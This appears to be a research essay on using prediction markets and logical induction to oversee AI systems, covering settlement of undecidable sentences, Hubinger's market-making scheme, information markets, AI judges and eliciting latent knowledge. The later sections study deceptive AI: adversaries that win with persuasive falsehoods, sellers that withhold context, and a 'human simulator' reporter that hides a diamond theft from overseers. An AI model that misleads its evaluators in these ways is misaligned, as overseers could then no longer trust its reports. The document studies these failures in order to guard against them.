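Constraint generation automates those trades. The program looks for a rule of probability that the current prices break, trades until they satisfy it, and repeats. Suppose "a storm hits" and "a power line fails" each cost 0.6, while "a storm hits and a power line fails" costs 0.1. The last price should be at least $0.6+0.6-1=0.2$. The program can sell one share of each of the first two sentences and buy one of the third, for a guaranteed profit of at least 0.1. These trades push the prices back towards coherence. The method is fast if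 the program checks only simple rules, but the prices may then still break more complicated ones.

Integer programming can find inconsistencies that don't match any rule on a prepared list. The designer writes the logical relationships as inequalities between variables that must be 0 or 1. A solver searches for the possible world in which a given set of bets does worst, so the market maker can tell whether the bets guarantee a profit. Good solvers often rule out large groups of worlds without examining each one, but the worst case still takes exponential time. If the designer stops the solver early, some inconsistencies may remain.

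### Asking about a sentence doesn't direct effort to it

In the 2016 algorithm, a query only looks up a price. If an overseer asks whether a schedule will cut off a hospital's power, the question doesn't affect which trader joins next or the search for prices, so the system does no extra computation to answer it.

Garrabrant and colleagues see no obvious way to direct a logical inductor to work on a particular question, and they list this among the algorithm's open problems. Their example is Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. They would like to direct the inductor to work on the conjecture and on sentences that might imply or refute it. They speculate that a separate program could allocate the computing time, using a partly trained logical inductor to identify related facts.

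Running the market for more days would help, but most of the extra computation would go to unrelated sentences. The overseer could also have the deductive process release theorems about the power network first, or put traders that specialise in power networks near the top of the list. Neither change breaks the guarantees, which hold for any order of theorems or traders, but the overseer would need to know in advance which theorems or traders are relevant.

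Markets with adaptive traders offer a more direct method. Under the logarithmic rule, doubling $b$ doubles both a trader's profit from correcting a price and the market maker's largest possible loss. The larger profit could justify more research before trading. This works only if the traders can choose how much to compute and respond to the reward, whereas the traders in logical induction are fixed programs.

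Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh argue more generally that markets could match computation to the difficulty of a problem, because different traders can be active for different inputs. They offer this as a reason to develop market-based systems but don't test it.

### Approximate prices and simpler traders

A practical version of logical induction could relax the daily limit on the merged trader's gains without losing the guarantee, because the proof requires only that the limits add up to a finite total. Limits of $1/(n(n+1))$ on day $n$ add up to 1, as the original limits do. On day 1,000, the new limit is about $10^{-6}$, while the original is about $10^{-301}$. A system that will run for only 1,000 days could use a limit of 0.001 each day.

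The search can also use the traders' orders to decide which prices to try next. In the example with traders A and B, repeatedly adding their whole demand to the price never reached the fixed point. If the search adds only a tenth of the demand each time, a price that starts at 0.5 comes within about 0.001 of the fixed point, 0.675, after ten steps.

This kind of adjustment may fail when there are many sentences. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note that it converges if the goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in one good's price never reduces demand for another. Traders that enforce coherence can break this condition. Suppose exactly one of three sentences is true, their prices are $p$, $q$ and $r$, and a trader orders $1-p-q-r$ shares of each. A rise in $p$ then reduces the trader's demand for the other two, so the adjustment may still converge, but the gross-substitutes result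 no longer guarantees it. For their own proposed markets, in which many goods are traded at once, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume that there is an effective way to compute the prices.

Simpler traders reduce other parts of the computation. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their construction also works with traders limited to linear time, although the market would then lose some of its guarantees. They also suggest restricting traders' orders to piecewise-linear formulas, which consist of straight segments. This simplifies each order but doesn't remove the PPAD problem, because piecewise-linear maps can still produce the hard cases.

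A public Python implementation has the user supply the traders, because listing every possible program would make even a small test impractical. Its worked example uses three sentences, including "Socrates is a man". The first trader buys one share of that sentence when the price is below 0.8 and nothing when it is above. The program finds a price at which the trader orders nothing, but any price between 0.8 and 1 would pass the same test. With so few traders, the result can depend on which acceptable price the search tries first.

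## Paying out on sentences that nothing settles

A market's prices carry information only if traders gain by being right. A bet on tomorrow's rain can pay out tomorrow, but a bet on "the operator will never stop testing the backup line" or "last month's schedule caused the outage" may never pay out, because no proof or observation might ever settle the question. The trader can still hope to resell its shares, but then it has to guess what other traders will pay, regardless of whether the sentence is true.

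Logical induction values shares in such sentences by their payoffs in the worlds consistent with what has been proved so far, but its theorems allow almost any price for a sentence that the axioms can't decide. Several proposals make the payment depend instead on the result of a game, a later trader's opinion, a person's final belief, or an AI judge's verdict. The price is then a credence about that outcome, and it helps an overseer only to the extent that the outcome matches the truth.

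### Turning a sentence into a game

Some sentences can settle in only one direction. A share in "the backup line will fail" can pay 1 if the line fails. For "the backup line will never fail", the market can give the buyer 1 immediately and take it back if the line fails.

Neither method works for the sentence "for every day x, there is a later day y on which the operator tests the backup line". A long record of tests doesn't prove it, since the operator might stop tomorrow, and a long gap doesn't refute it, since another test might still come.

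One idea is to check the sentence on a growing range of numbers and adjust the payment every day. In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give a simple case in which this fails. The sentence "there is a number x at least as large as every number y" is false, but when only the numbers from 1 to t are checked, x = t makes it true, so the share would be worth 1 every day. They prove that if sentences may contain four alternating uses of "for all" and "there is", no computable rule can assign daily values that tend to 1 for every true sentence and to 0 for every false one.

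In arithmetic, two quantifiers are enough to rule out such a rule. If one existed, a sentence of the form "for all x there is a y" would be true exactly when there is a day after which its value is always above 1/2. Every sentence of this form could then be rewritten in the form "there is an x such that for all y", and logicians have proved that no general method of rewriting exists.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore have the two sides of each bet play a game adapted from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. The holder of a share defends the sentence, and the trader on the other side attacks it. The attacker picks a finite set of numbers at each "for all", and the defender picks one at each "there is". This leaves a claim that a computer can check or an observer can record, and the winner receives 1.

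Suppose the defender pays 0.7 for a share in the sentence about the backup line, and the attacker puts up the other 0.3. The attacker names day 1,000, and the defender replies with days 1,001 to 1,090. They are now betting on whether the operator tests the line at least once in those 90 days. If the operator does, the defender gains 0.3; if not, the attacker gains 0.7. The attacker wants to name a day after the last test, while the defender wants to name enough days to cover the longest likely gap between tests.

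These prices are easy to compute. Each trader's order for a sentence depends only on that sentence's price, so the prices don't have to be found all together. But traders have to estimate the prices of related sentences themselves.

The paper's main theorem states that a price tends to 1 if the defender has a computable strategy that beats every computable attack, and to 0 if the attacker has such a strategy. If it didn't, a trader with the winning strategy could keep buying at a discount and winning. But this argument assumes that every game ends. The rules let players pass while they work out a move, with no deadline. In the backup-line game, the defender could wait for the next test and then name that day. If no test ever came, the defender would wait forever and never lose. A 90-day limit would end the game, but the share would then be a bet on a test within 90 days.

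The theorem can't hold as stated for arithmetic sentences of the form "for all x there is a y". If the sentence is true, the defender can win by searching for a suitable y. If it is false, the attacker can win by naming an x that has none. One side therefore always has a computable winning strategy, so the theorem implies that the price of every such sentence tends to the truth. No computable rule can achieve this. A deadline for moves might repair the proof, but any version of the market will still misprice some of these sentences.

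The game also needs particular cases that somebody can check. "Last month's schedule caused the outage" doesn't break down into any.

### Paying traders to agree with a later trader

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, settle bets with the opinion of a trader who has seen more evidence. Traders arrive one at a time. Each one sees a private clue and all the earlier reports, and then reports a probability. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last report, $r$, then takes the place of the truth in the logarithmic market scoring rule, so a trader that moved the price from $p$ to $p'$ receives

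$$r\ln\frac{p'}{p}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-p'}{1-p}.$$

For example, a trader that moves the price from 0.5 to 0.7 gains 0.17 if the last report is 0.8, and loses 0.17 if it is 0.4.

The last few traders receive a flat fee, because a trader too close to the end could influence the report that settles its own bet. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the price is 0.5 and the first trader's clue will move its credence to either 0.49 or 0.99. The next trader has a very weak clue, and its report settles the bet. If the first trader's credence is 0.49 and it reports this honestly, it earns almost nothing. If it reports 0.99 instead, the next trader believes it and also reports about 0.99, so the first trader earns 0.64.

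With enough traders in between, their independent clues outweigh the lie. If each clue is a yes-or-no signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, the paper's formula requires six later traders. A designer who wanted about 30 scored traders would then pay the last six a flat fee and close the market with probability 1/36 after each report.

Under these rules, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no trader expects to gain by lying if all the others are honest. The proof assumes that the traders reason perfectly from the same prior beliefs and that their clues are independent once the true answer is fixed. Copies of a single language model are unlikely to have independent clues because they tend to be wrong about the same questions. Later copies may therefore repeat an earlier one's mistake instead of correcting it. If they all share a misconception, the last trader confirms it,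 and the traders that moved the price towards it make money.

Honesty is one of several equilibria. In another, all the traders repeat the same number whatever their clues, but they then earn nothing from the scoring rule. In a third, they all swap the meanings of Yes and No. If the market opens at 0.5, this pays exactly as well as honesty, because the formula treats the two answers alike.

*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), which considers using these markets to settle which claims are relevant to each other, raises the further concern that the last trader has great power over everyone else's payments. The theory also assumes that traders don't care about the outcome and that their predictions don't affect it. A market on whether a maintenance schedule is safe would break the second assumption if the price determined whether the schedule went ahead.

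Experiments with human traders have been fairly encouraging, though they predate the 2023 design. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes one in which self-resolving markets estimated the share of balls that were black as accurately as ordinary markets. The review suggests participants may not have understood how their market differed from an ordinary one. In another experiment, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than ordinary ones.

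*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a simpler rule for play-money markets. A random draw picks the winning side, and each side's chance of winning equals its final price. Traders can also share their evidence in a chat, and the paper argues that they can easily reach an equilibrium in which they do so and trade as if the truth would settle the market. An overseer could then read their reasons as well as the price. But because the draw depends only on the price, a group that agreed on a false answer would lose nothing by it.

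### Predicting what a person will finally believe

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed AI safety via market making, a scheme in which a person's considered opinion settles the bet. One model, the market maker, predicts the probability that the person will answer yes to a question at the end of a discussion. A second model, the adversary, shows the person whatever argument will change that prediction most. The market maker then predicts again, and the process repeats until the prediction stops changing. Training rewards the market maker for predicting the person's final answer and the adversary for how much the prediction changes at each step. After training, the developers discard the adversary and keep the market maker.

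Suppose the question is whether a schedule puts a hospital at risk, and the market maker gives a 0.2 probability that an engineer will end up answering yes. The adversary points out an overloaded transformer, and the prediction rises to 0.7. After enough training, the market maker should predict 0.7 before the adversary raises the transformer. Ideally, when a prediction is stable, nothing the adversary could show the engineer would change it.

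The adversary has to be myopic, meaning that it optimizes only for the current step. An adversary that planned ahead could raise a false alarm in one step, correct it in the next, and collect a reward for both changes.

A false argument might persuade the engineer more than any true one. Hubinger replies that exposing a falsehood also causes a large change, so the adversary has a reason to do it in the next round. Each new copy of the adversary could question the previous copy and inspect its internal workings for signs of deception. The market maker would learn to expect the exposure, and lies would stop affecting its predictions. But Hubinger concedes that some falsehoods may remain more convincing than the truth even after the engineer has heard every counterargument, in which case the prediction would settle on the falsehood.

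Critics also doubted that the training would converge. Once the market maker predicts the final answer correctly from the start, the adversary earns nothing, so it may do better by being unpredictable. Suppose a person estimates how many of 100 hidden coins show heads by assuming that half of the unseen ones do. Each coin the adversary reveals changes the estimate by half a head. If the adversary picks coins at random and doesn't reveal them all, the market maker can't know what the final estimate will be. Hubinger replied that an adversary isn't myopic in the required sense if it takes into account how the market maker has learned to predict it, but acknowledged that myopic rewards alone don't guarantee a myopic adversary.

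In *From Competition to Coordination* (November 2025), Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues tested a simplified version with no human and no training. They prompted one language model to play both roles. As market maker, it gave a judgement with its reasons and a probability. As trader, it wrote an argument to change that probability as much as possible. They stopped after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other.

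They ran 16 models on five sets of questions and compared the accuracy of the last judgement with that of the first. The table shows the average change in percentage points for each model family.

| Questions | GPT | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Everyday moral dilemmas | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| General common sense | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| Basic moral judgements | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
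| Justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

There were large differences between models that the averages don't show. Qwen 8B improved by 11 to 18 points on every set, while GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B each got worse on four of the five. Llama's gain on common misconceptions came mostly from its 70-billion-parameter model, which improved by 17 points.

The improvement is measured against the model's first answer, so some of it may come from giving the model several attempts. Gho and colleagues also found market making up to 8 per cent more accurate than debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers. But they assumed that both roles would act in good faith and did not test deliberately deceptive traders, so the objection about persuasive falsehoods remains open.

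### Sellers who leave out the context

An argument can mislead without containing anything false. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which a buyer pays for information after reading it. The buyer initially gives an event a probability of 0.1. The seller knows two relevant facts. The first alone raises the buyer's forecast to 0.4, but adding the second lowers it to 0.2. If the event is a power cut, the first fact might be that a transformer is overheating, and the second that engineers will move most of its load elsewhere next week.

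On the logarithmic score, a buyer who has read only the alarming fact expects it to improve the forecast by 0.31, while a buyer who has read both facts expects only 0.04. If the seller's payment depends on these estimates, the seller earns more by leaving out the context. Yet the alarming fact alone makes the forecast worse. Someone who knows both facts and believes 0.2 expects the resulting forecast of 0.4 to score 0.05 lower than the original forecast of 0.1.

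Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose one remedy for buyers and another for training AI models. The remedy for buyers is a recursive inspection protocol, in which an AI agent reads the offers on the buyer's behalf. Before deciding what to buy, the agent can return to the market for information about those offers, then for information about that information, down to a fixed depth. In the example, a second seller could profit by supplying the missing context.

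The agent must still have the information it bought at the deeper levels when it makes the final decision. Suppose it is choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice, and boiled legumes are best. One offer contains a warning that legumes are toxic, and another contains a warning that rice is unhealthy. While checking these offers, the agent learns that boiling removes the toxins. If it forgets this before choosing the meal, the best it can do is choose rice.

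They prove that an ideal Bayesian buyer does at least as well on average with this protocol as with any other that bases decisions only on purchased information and the offers being considered. The average is over all the offers the buyer might receive, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a good result in any particular case. They built a server that runs the protocol but do not report how well it performs.

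They extend Hubinger's scheme beyond yes-or-no questions for training AI models. Copies of one model take turns providing information, and after each turn a human evaluator notes what they would now decide. At the end, the evaluator uses everything the copies revealed to estimate how much each turn improved the decision. In the forecasting example, a copy that gave only the alarming fact would score −0.05, and another that then added the context would score +0.09. A copy no longer benefits from leaving out the context, because another copy can earn a reward by supplying it.

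However, this scheme can suppress a truth that is expensive to defend. Suppose option A is better than option B by 1 unit, but the evaluator initially prefers B. One cheap fact favours A, another cheap fact seems to refute the first, and answering the refutation costs 100 units. No copy will spend 100 units to defend a gain of 1, so the first copy keeps quiet about A and the evaluator chooses B. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the loss never exceeds the cost of defending the right answer, but they haven't yet done so. An overseer would face this problem when judging a complicated maintenance schedule, where a misleading objection might take one sentence and the correct reply hundreds of pages.

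### Letting AI models judge

The simplest substitute is to have an AI model decide whether the sentence is true and pay the traders accordingly. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) measured how often such judges are wrong, using 1,189 questions that had already settled on the prediction market Kalshi. Three fairly small or older models, GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, received the same search results for each question and answered yes or no.

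Each model was right on 81 to 82 per cent of the questions, and a vote weighted by their confidence was right on 83.4 per cent. If the models' errors had been independent, a simple majority vote would have reached about 91 per cent, but the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. Accuracy varied by subject, from 93 per cent on sports to 58 per cent on companies.

Agreement between the models was a good guide to accuracy, especially when their average confidence was high.

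| The three models | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, with high confidence | 563 | 97.9% |
| Agreed, with lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% |
| Disagreed | 211 | 57.8% |

A market could therefore let the models settle the 47 per cent of questions in the top row and send the rest to people. UMA, which settles bets for the prediction market Polymarket, saves human effort differently. It accepts a proposed answer unless somebody challenges it within a set period. About 1.5 per cent of answers are challenged, and UMA's members vote on those.

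Kota also tried letting the models read each other's reasoning and answer again. Accuracy was only 76.1 per cent, which Kota attributes to confident but mistaken models persuading the others. But only 88 of 3,567 individual answers changed in the second round, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. Most of the drop must have been there in the first round, before any discussion, perhaps because the prompts were different.

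Errors by the judge also distort the prices. Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict at random on 17 per cent of sentences, and the traders know this. A share in a sentence with credence $c$ is then worth

$$0.83\,c+0.17\,(1-c).$$

If the traders' credence in "a hospital will lose power" is 0.02, the price will be about 0.18. Even a sentence that every trader knows to be false will trade at 0.17. An overseer who knows the error rate can calculate the credence from the price.

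That correction fails if traders can predict which mistakes the judge will make. One of Kota's questions was whether the S&P 500 would rise above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and the start of 2026. It did, but the search results contained only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and all three models answered no. A trader that knew both the index and the models' habits would have sold Yes shares, pushing the price towards 0. The price would then have reflected how the trader expected the judge to answer rather than what the trader knew about the index.

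Kota could count the judges' errors because Kalshi had recorded an answer to every question. No such record exists for the claim "last month's schedule caused the outage". Three models might agree on it with high confidence, but the 97.9 per cent figure comes from questions with known answers and may not apply to this claim.

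## Whether prices on human sentences show what the system knows

When traders bet on a judge's mistakes, the price may not show what they have worked out. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe the same problem for neural networks in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They ask how to train a capable AI system to report what it has learned about the world, including facts its trainers can't check.

### A diamond behind a camera

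"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A network in the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake while the footage still shows a diamond on its pedestal. To predict that footage correctly, the network must have represented the theft in some form.

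The developers could add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on these cases. A "direct translator" finds the part of the computation that concerns the diamond and converts it into an answer. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. The two agree whenever the person is right, and any mistake in the training answers favours the simulator.

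The same thing can happen in a market. Suppose a judge who sees only the footage settles shares in "the diamond is in the vault". Two Kelly bettors, the translator and the simulator, have equal wealth and credences of 0.10 and 0.95, so the price is 0.525. The judge sees a diamond and rules the sentence true. The translator's share of the money falls from 50 to 9.5 per cent, and in the next case of this kind the price is 0.87. In ordinary cases both traders place the same bets, so the translator never wins the money back.

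A designer could give shorter programs more starting money. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar preference for simple reporters, which could favour the translator because it only has to specify how human concepts appear in the predictor, while a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the translation may get longer as the predictor grows, while the model of the human stays the same length. Each mistaken verdict also cuts the translator's advantage by a factor of 9.5. If the translator starts with 1,024 times the simulator's money, then after four mistakes the simulator has about eight times the translator's.

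Better judges, such as the person who planned an attack, could settle the bets, but this helps only up to a point. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with 100 software flaws that people could think of. The attacker exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. If the attacker settles the bet, a trader that imitates the observer would lose money. A trader that checks all 100 flaws would not, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands. AI assistants could teach the judges more physics, but training a network to exploit a fact may take much less computation than discovering the fact in a form people can follow. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any proposal for which they can describe a plausible failure, without showing that the failure is likely.

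Sometimes the overseer can open the vault. Suppose an inspector opens it on a random tenth of days, and the camera judge settles the bets on the rest. A share is then worth 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.865 to the translator, so the price stays high despite the theft. Refunding all bets on days without an inspection works better, because traders then gain or lose only when an inspector has checked the vault, and the price can fall to 0.10. This method works only if the inspector can recognise a good fake and an inspection can settle whether the sentence is true.

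### When knowledge earns money

The case for a market is that nobody has to find the translator in advance. Any trader that can turn its knowledge into a bet on the overseer's sentence has an incentive to, provided the truth settles the bet. For example, if the price is 0.95 and a trader's credence is 0.10, the trader expects to gain 0.85 on each share it sells. If the predictor's computation and the right translation are both efficient, a logical inductor will eventually include a trader that combines them, and that trader will keep selling while the price is too high.

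Under the camera judge, a trader that knows about the theft can't expect to profit from this sentence. It expects a 95 per cent chance of having to pay out on each share it sells at 0.95, so its expected gain is zero. It could still become rich without ever trading the sentence about the diamond, by betting on the footage itself, because knowing about the theft may help it predict a small flicker in the image.

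Gho and colleagues present their market-making scheme as a way to elicit honest beliefs, and cite work on latent knowledge as motivation. But their experiment measured only accuracy, and a model's answers can become more accurate even if it was hiding nothing. To test for latent knowledge, an experimenter would need cases where a model demonstrably uses a fact but gives a false answer about it. Gho and colleagues also report that accuracy gains were largest for mid-sized models, whereas the worry about latent knowledge grows with a model's abilities.

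### Concepts that no sentence expresses

A trader with the right incentives still has to connect its knowledge to the overseer's words. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report on latent knowledge, called this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's the core difficulty. In an easy case, a person thinks of the diamond as in the vault, in a thief's bag or abroad, while the predictor records what is at each point in space. A short program can find the diamond among those points and choose the matching category.

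The mapping is harder to find if the network's calculations don't resemble concepts people would recognise. Christiano and colleagues worry most about this kind of mismatch. They call finding the mapping "ontology identification". An ontology is the set of things that a model treats as existing.

Coherent prices don't ensure that the system's internal variables are correctly translated into human sentences. Suppose the system represents the theft of a diamond as "variable 38 equals variable 187". The market prices this sentence at 0.90, because the system's own records will settle it, and prices "the diamond is in the vault" at 0.95. If the axioms proved that the two sentences can't both be true, a trader could sell one share of each for 1.85, pay out at most 1, and keep at least 0.85. But the connection between the variables and the diamond depends on how training happened to arrange the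 network. Unless the axioms include that connection, the two prices are coherent.

Comparing many cases might reveal that something is wrong. Tampering might be obvious in one break-in and hidden in another that is nearly identical. A human simulator would report only the obvious one, and a person comparing the answers could notice the pattern. Christiano and colleagues respond that a bad reporter could learn to make its false answers consistent across cases.

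Some sentences may have no correct translation. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that what people care about depends on concepts in their own models of the world, which may not match anything outside those models. Someone may care whether ghosts are happy, but if there are no ghosts, no fact about the world can make "ghosts are happy" true or false. Trees, by contrast, form a repeating pattern that even an alien could recognise and use to make predictions. A sentence such as "this schedule is safe" may fall in between, with a clear meaning for the kinds of failure that engineers know about and an unclear one for new kinds.

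A market can still price such a sentence if a judge will rule on it. If a judge agreed to settle "the ghosts are happy", a price of 0.3 would be a reasonable forecast of the ruling but would contain no information about ghosts. One reply to Wentworth's essay suggests that an AI system should learn how people would want to revise a concept that turns out to refer to nothing. Christiano and colleagues avoid these cases by considering only plain questions about concrete things, such as whether the diamond is in the room. They argue that honest answers to such questions may be enough to deploy AI safely.

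### Knowing everything that a trader knows

We need an account of what a trader believes apart from its bets before we can say that a price leaves out something the trader knows. Christiano's earlier essay *Towards formalizing universality* attempts a general definition. Informally, a question-answering system is universal if an observer would trust its answers over any beliefs that someone could reasonably attribute to a simpler computation. The system's beliefs are the answers it gives, while the computation's beliefs can come from any reasonable interpretation of it. For example, one could interpret a chess program as trying to win and infer what it believes about the rules.

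Let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the observer's expectations, $\mathbb{E}^1$ for the system's and $\mathbb{E}^2$ for those attributed to the computation. The system dominates the computation if

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[X\mid\Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbb{E}^1[X]\mid\Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\bigr]$$

for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple fact $\Phi$ about the two sets of beliefs. In other words, whatever the observer learns about both sets of beliefs, their best estimate of $X$ is still the answer they expect the system to give.

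In the vault example, the system is the market and the computation is one of its traders. Suppose the overseer learns that the price of "the diamond is in the vault" is 0.95, and that a reasonable reading of the trader's computation gives a theft a probability of 0.90. If the overseer's own probability that the diamond is in the vault then drops below 0.95, the market doesn't dominate the trader.

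Logical induction guarantees less than universality. Its criterion only limits traders' profits, so prices can meet it while ignoring a belief that never affects a trader's orders. Universality would require prices to reflect that belief too. Christiano's hard cases include a computation that simulates every atom in a room containing two people. The computation arguably has beliefs about the people, though nothing in it refers to them. A universal system would need to search for hypotheses that link atoms to people and test them against known facts. Traders could do this search, and those who found the right hypothesis would make money whenever somebody could settle whether a sentence about the people was true.

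Christiano describes the definition as preliminary. It doesn't specify which interpretations are reasonable, and it depends on who the observer is. An observer persuaded by false answers may count a system as universal when it isn't reliable. Requiring the system to be more accurate about every quantity would avoid this, but no system could meet that requirement, because even learning a true fact moves some estimates in the wrong direction.

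### Prices and average beliefs

Even when every trader bets honestly and the truth settles every bet, the price can differ from the traders' average credence. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, analysed traders who maximise their expected winnings, can't affect the price individually, and have budgets unrelated to their beliefs. Each one spends its whole budget on Yes if its credence is above the price $p$, and on No if it is below. Let $F$ be the fraction of traders with credences above $p$. Their money buys Yes shares at $p$ each, and the rest buys No shares at $1-p$ each. The market must issue equal numbers of both, so

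$$\frac{F}{p}=\frac{1-F}{1-p},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad F=p.$$

At a price of 0.5, half the traders have credences above 0.5 and half below, but the price doesn't show how far above or below. The average credence could be close to 0.75, if the upper half are almost certain of Yes and the lower half are just under 0.5, or close to 0.25, if the lower half are almost certain of No and the upper half are just over 0.5. At a price of $p$, the average can be anywhere between $p^2$ and $2p-p^2$.

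| Price | Lowest average credence | Highest average credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

The bounds still hold if traders learn from the price. Manski shows that if each trader moves its credence only part of the way towards the price, the price stays the same, because each credence remains on the same side of it.

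Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that the bounds depend on traders staking all their wealth. If traders are Kelly bettors, who stake only part of it, the price equals their wealth-weighted average credence. With other common attitudes to risk, the price was usually within a percentage point of the average credence when credences were spread over a range of ten points. The gap grew when credences were more spread out or the price was near 0 or 1. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a share in George W. Bush's re-election cost $0.55, while polls found that 62 per cent of people thought Bush was more likely to win. Wolfers and Zitzewitz fitted several belief distributions to these two figures, and the average credence was close to 0.55 each time.

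A designer who builds the traders can choose how they bet, so Manski's bounds are easier to avoid inside an AI system than in a human market. However, the average credence may not be what the overseer needs. Suppose 99 equally rich Kelly bettors give an outage a credence of 0.02, and one more, who has found the overloaded transformer, gives it 0.99. The price is the average, about 0.03, which barely reflects the discovery. An overseer who could list the individual credences would see the 0.99 immediately.

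Averaging also ignores whether traders have the same evidence. Suppose a question starts at even odds, and two traders each see a clue that points to Yes and is right 70 per cent of the time, so each has a credence of 0.7. The average is also 0.7, which is right if they saw the same clue, but two independent clues would justify a credence of 0.84.

Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a blog post about an early draft of Manski's paper, objected instead that the case for markets rests on how well prices predict events, and that nobody had claimed prices equal the average belief. This is a good defence of public prediction markets, where people mainly want a forecast. But an overseer who wants to know what one component has worked out needs more than a forecast that is accurate on most questions.

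Attitudes to risk also affect how far a single trade moves the price. Hassoun (2026), in *Probabilistic Beliefs in Forecasting and Prediction Markets*, models a cautious trader facing the logarithmic market maker. Let $x$ be the log-odds of the price, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $e$ the log-odds of the trader's credence. If the two are close, the trade changes the log-odds to approximately

$$x+\kappa\,(e-x),\qquad \kappa=\frac{\tau}{b},$$

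where $\tau$ measures the trader's tolerance for risk and $b$ is the market maker's liquidity parameter. When $\kappa$ is 0.25, a trader with a credence of 0.6 moves the price from 0.5 to only 0.525. An overseer who knows $\kappa$ can work backwards from the change in price to the credence. In a machine market the designer sets $b$ and may also set $\tau$, so this should be straightforward.

Hassoun had to estimate $\kappa$ from price movements on Polymarket, where slowly changing beliefs can look the same as a slowly responding price. Forecasts were most accurate when the estimate was near 1, with an average Brier score of 0.181, compared with 0.186 when the estimate averaged 0.43 and 0.199 when it averaged 2.83. Hassoun's interpretation assumes that most Polymarket trades go through an automated market maker. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, state that Polymarket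 instead matches buyers' orders with sellers'. If they are right, the estimates still describe how quickly prices adjusted, but they don't measure the ratio in the formula.

### Paying for reasons as well as prices

The main purpose of *Evidence Markets* is to recover the reasons behind a price. Traders can submit evidence, change the price, or do both. The market uses the logarithmic rule, but its liquidity parameter $\beta$ falls as good evidence accumulates. A trader that moves the probability of the eventual outcome from $q_{\text{old}}$ to $q_{\text{new}}$ receives

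$$\beta_{\text{new}}\ln q_{\text{new}}-\beta_{\text{old}}\ln q_{\text{old}}.$$

Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so lowering $\beta$ earns the trader money even if the probability stays the same. If a piece of evidence lowers $\beta$ from 100 to 90 at a price of 0.5, the trader earns 6.9 whether the answer is Yes or No. At a price of 0.95, it earns 0.5 if the answer is Yes and 30 if the answer is No. A trader that agrees with the price of 0.95 expects to earn only 2.0, so traders expect to earn less from evidence when the market is already confident.

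In the vault example, a trader with a credence of 0.10 could submit evidence of the theft while the price is 0.95. The trader expects to earn 27 for the evidence alone if the truth settles the market, but only 2.0 if the camera judge settles it. The payment makes disclosure somewhat more attractive even with a poor judge, and an overseer who reads the evidence may learn of the theft although the price hardly moves.

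To judge the quality of evidence in a market that an outside event will settle, Hossain and colleagues propose asking a language model for its probabilities before and after it reads a submission. The submission's score is the size of the change, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This rule rewards misleading submissions. In the earlier example of the overheating transformer, the alarming fact moves the forecast from 0.1 to 0.4, and the context brings it down to 0.2. The two facts score 0.04 if submitted together but a total of 0.40 if submitted one after the other, so a trader gains by submitting the alarming fact first and the context later.

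When no outside event will settle a question, the evidence can decide the outcome. After $K$ pieces have arrived, the market computes the share of evidence that supports each answer, and a lottery picks the winner, with better odds for better-supported answers. A temperature $\tau$, unrelated to Hassoun's, controls how random the lottery is. Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader that withholds some of its $m$ pieces of evidence can change its own probabilities for the result by at most $m/(\tau K)$ in total. Setting $\tau$ high therefore removes most of the reason to withhold evidence.

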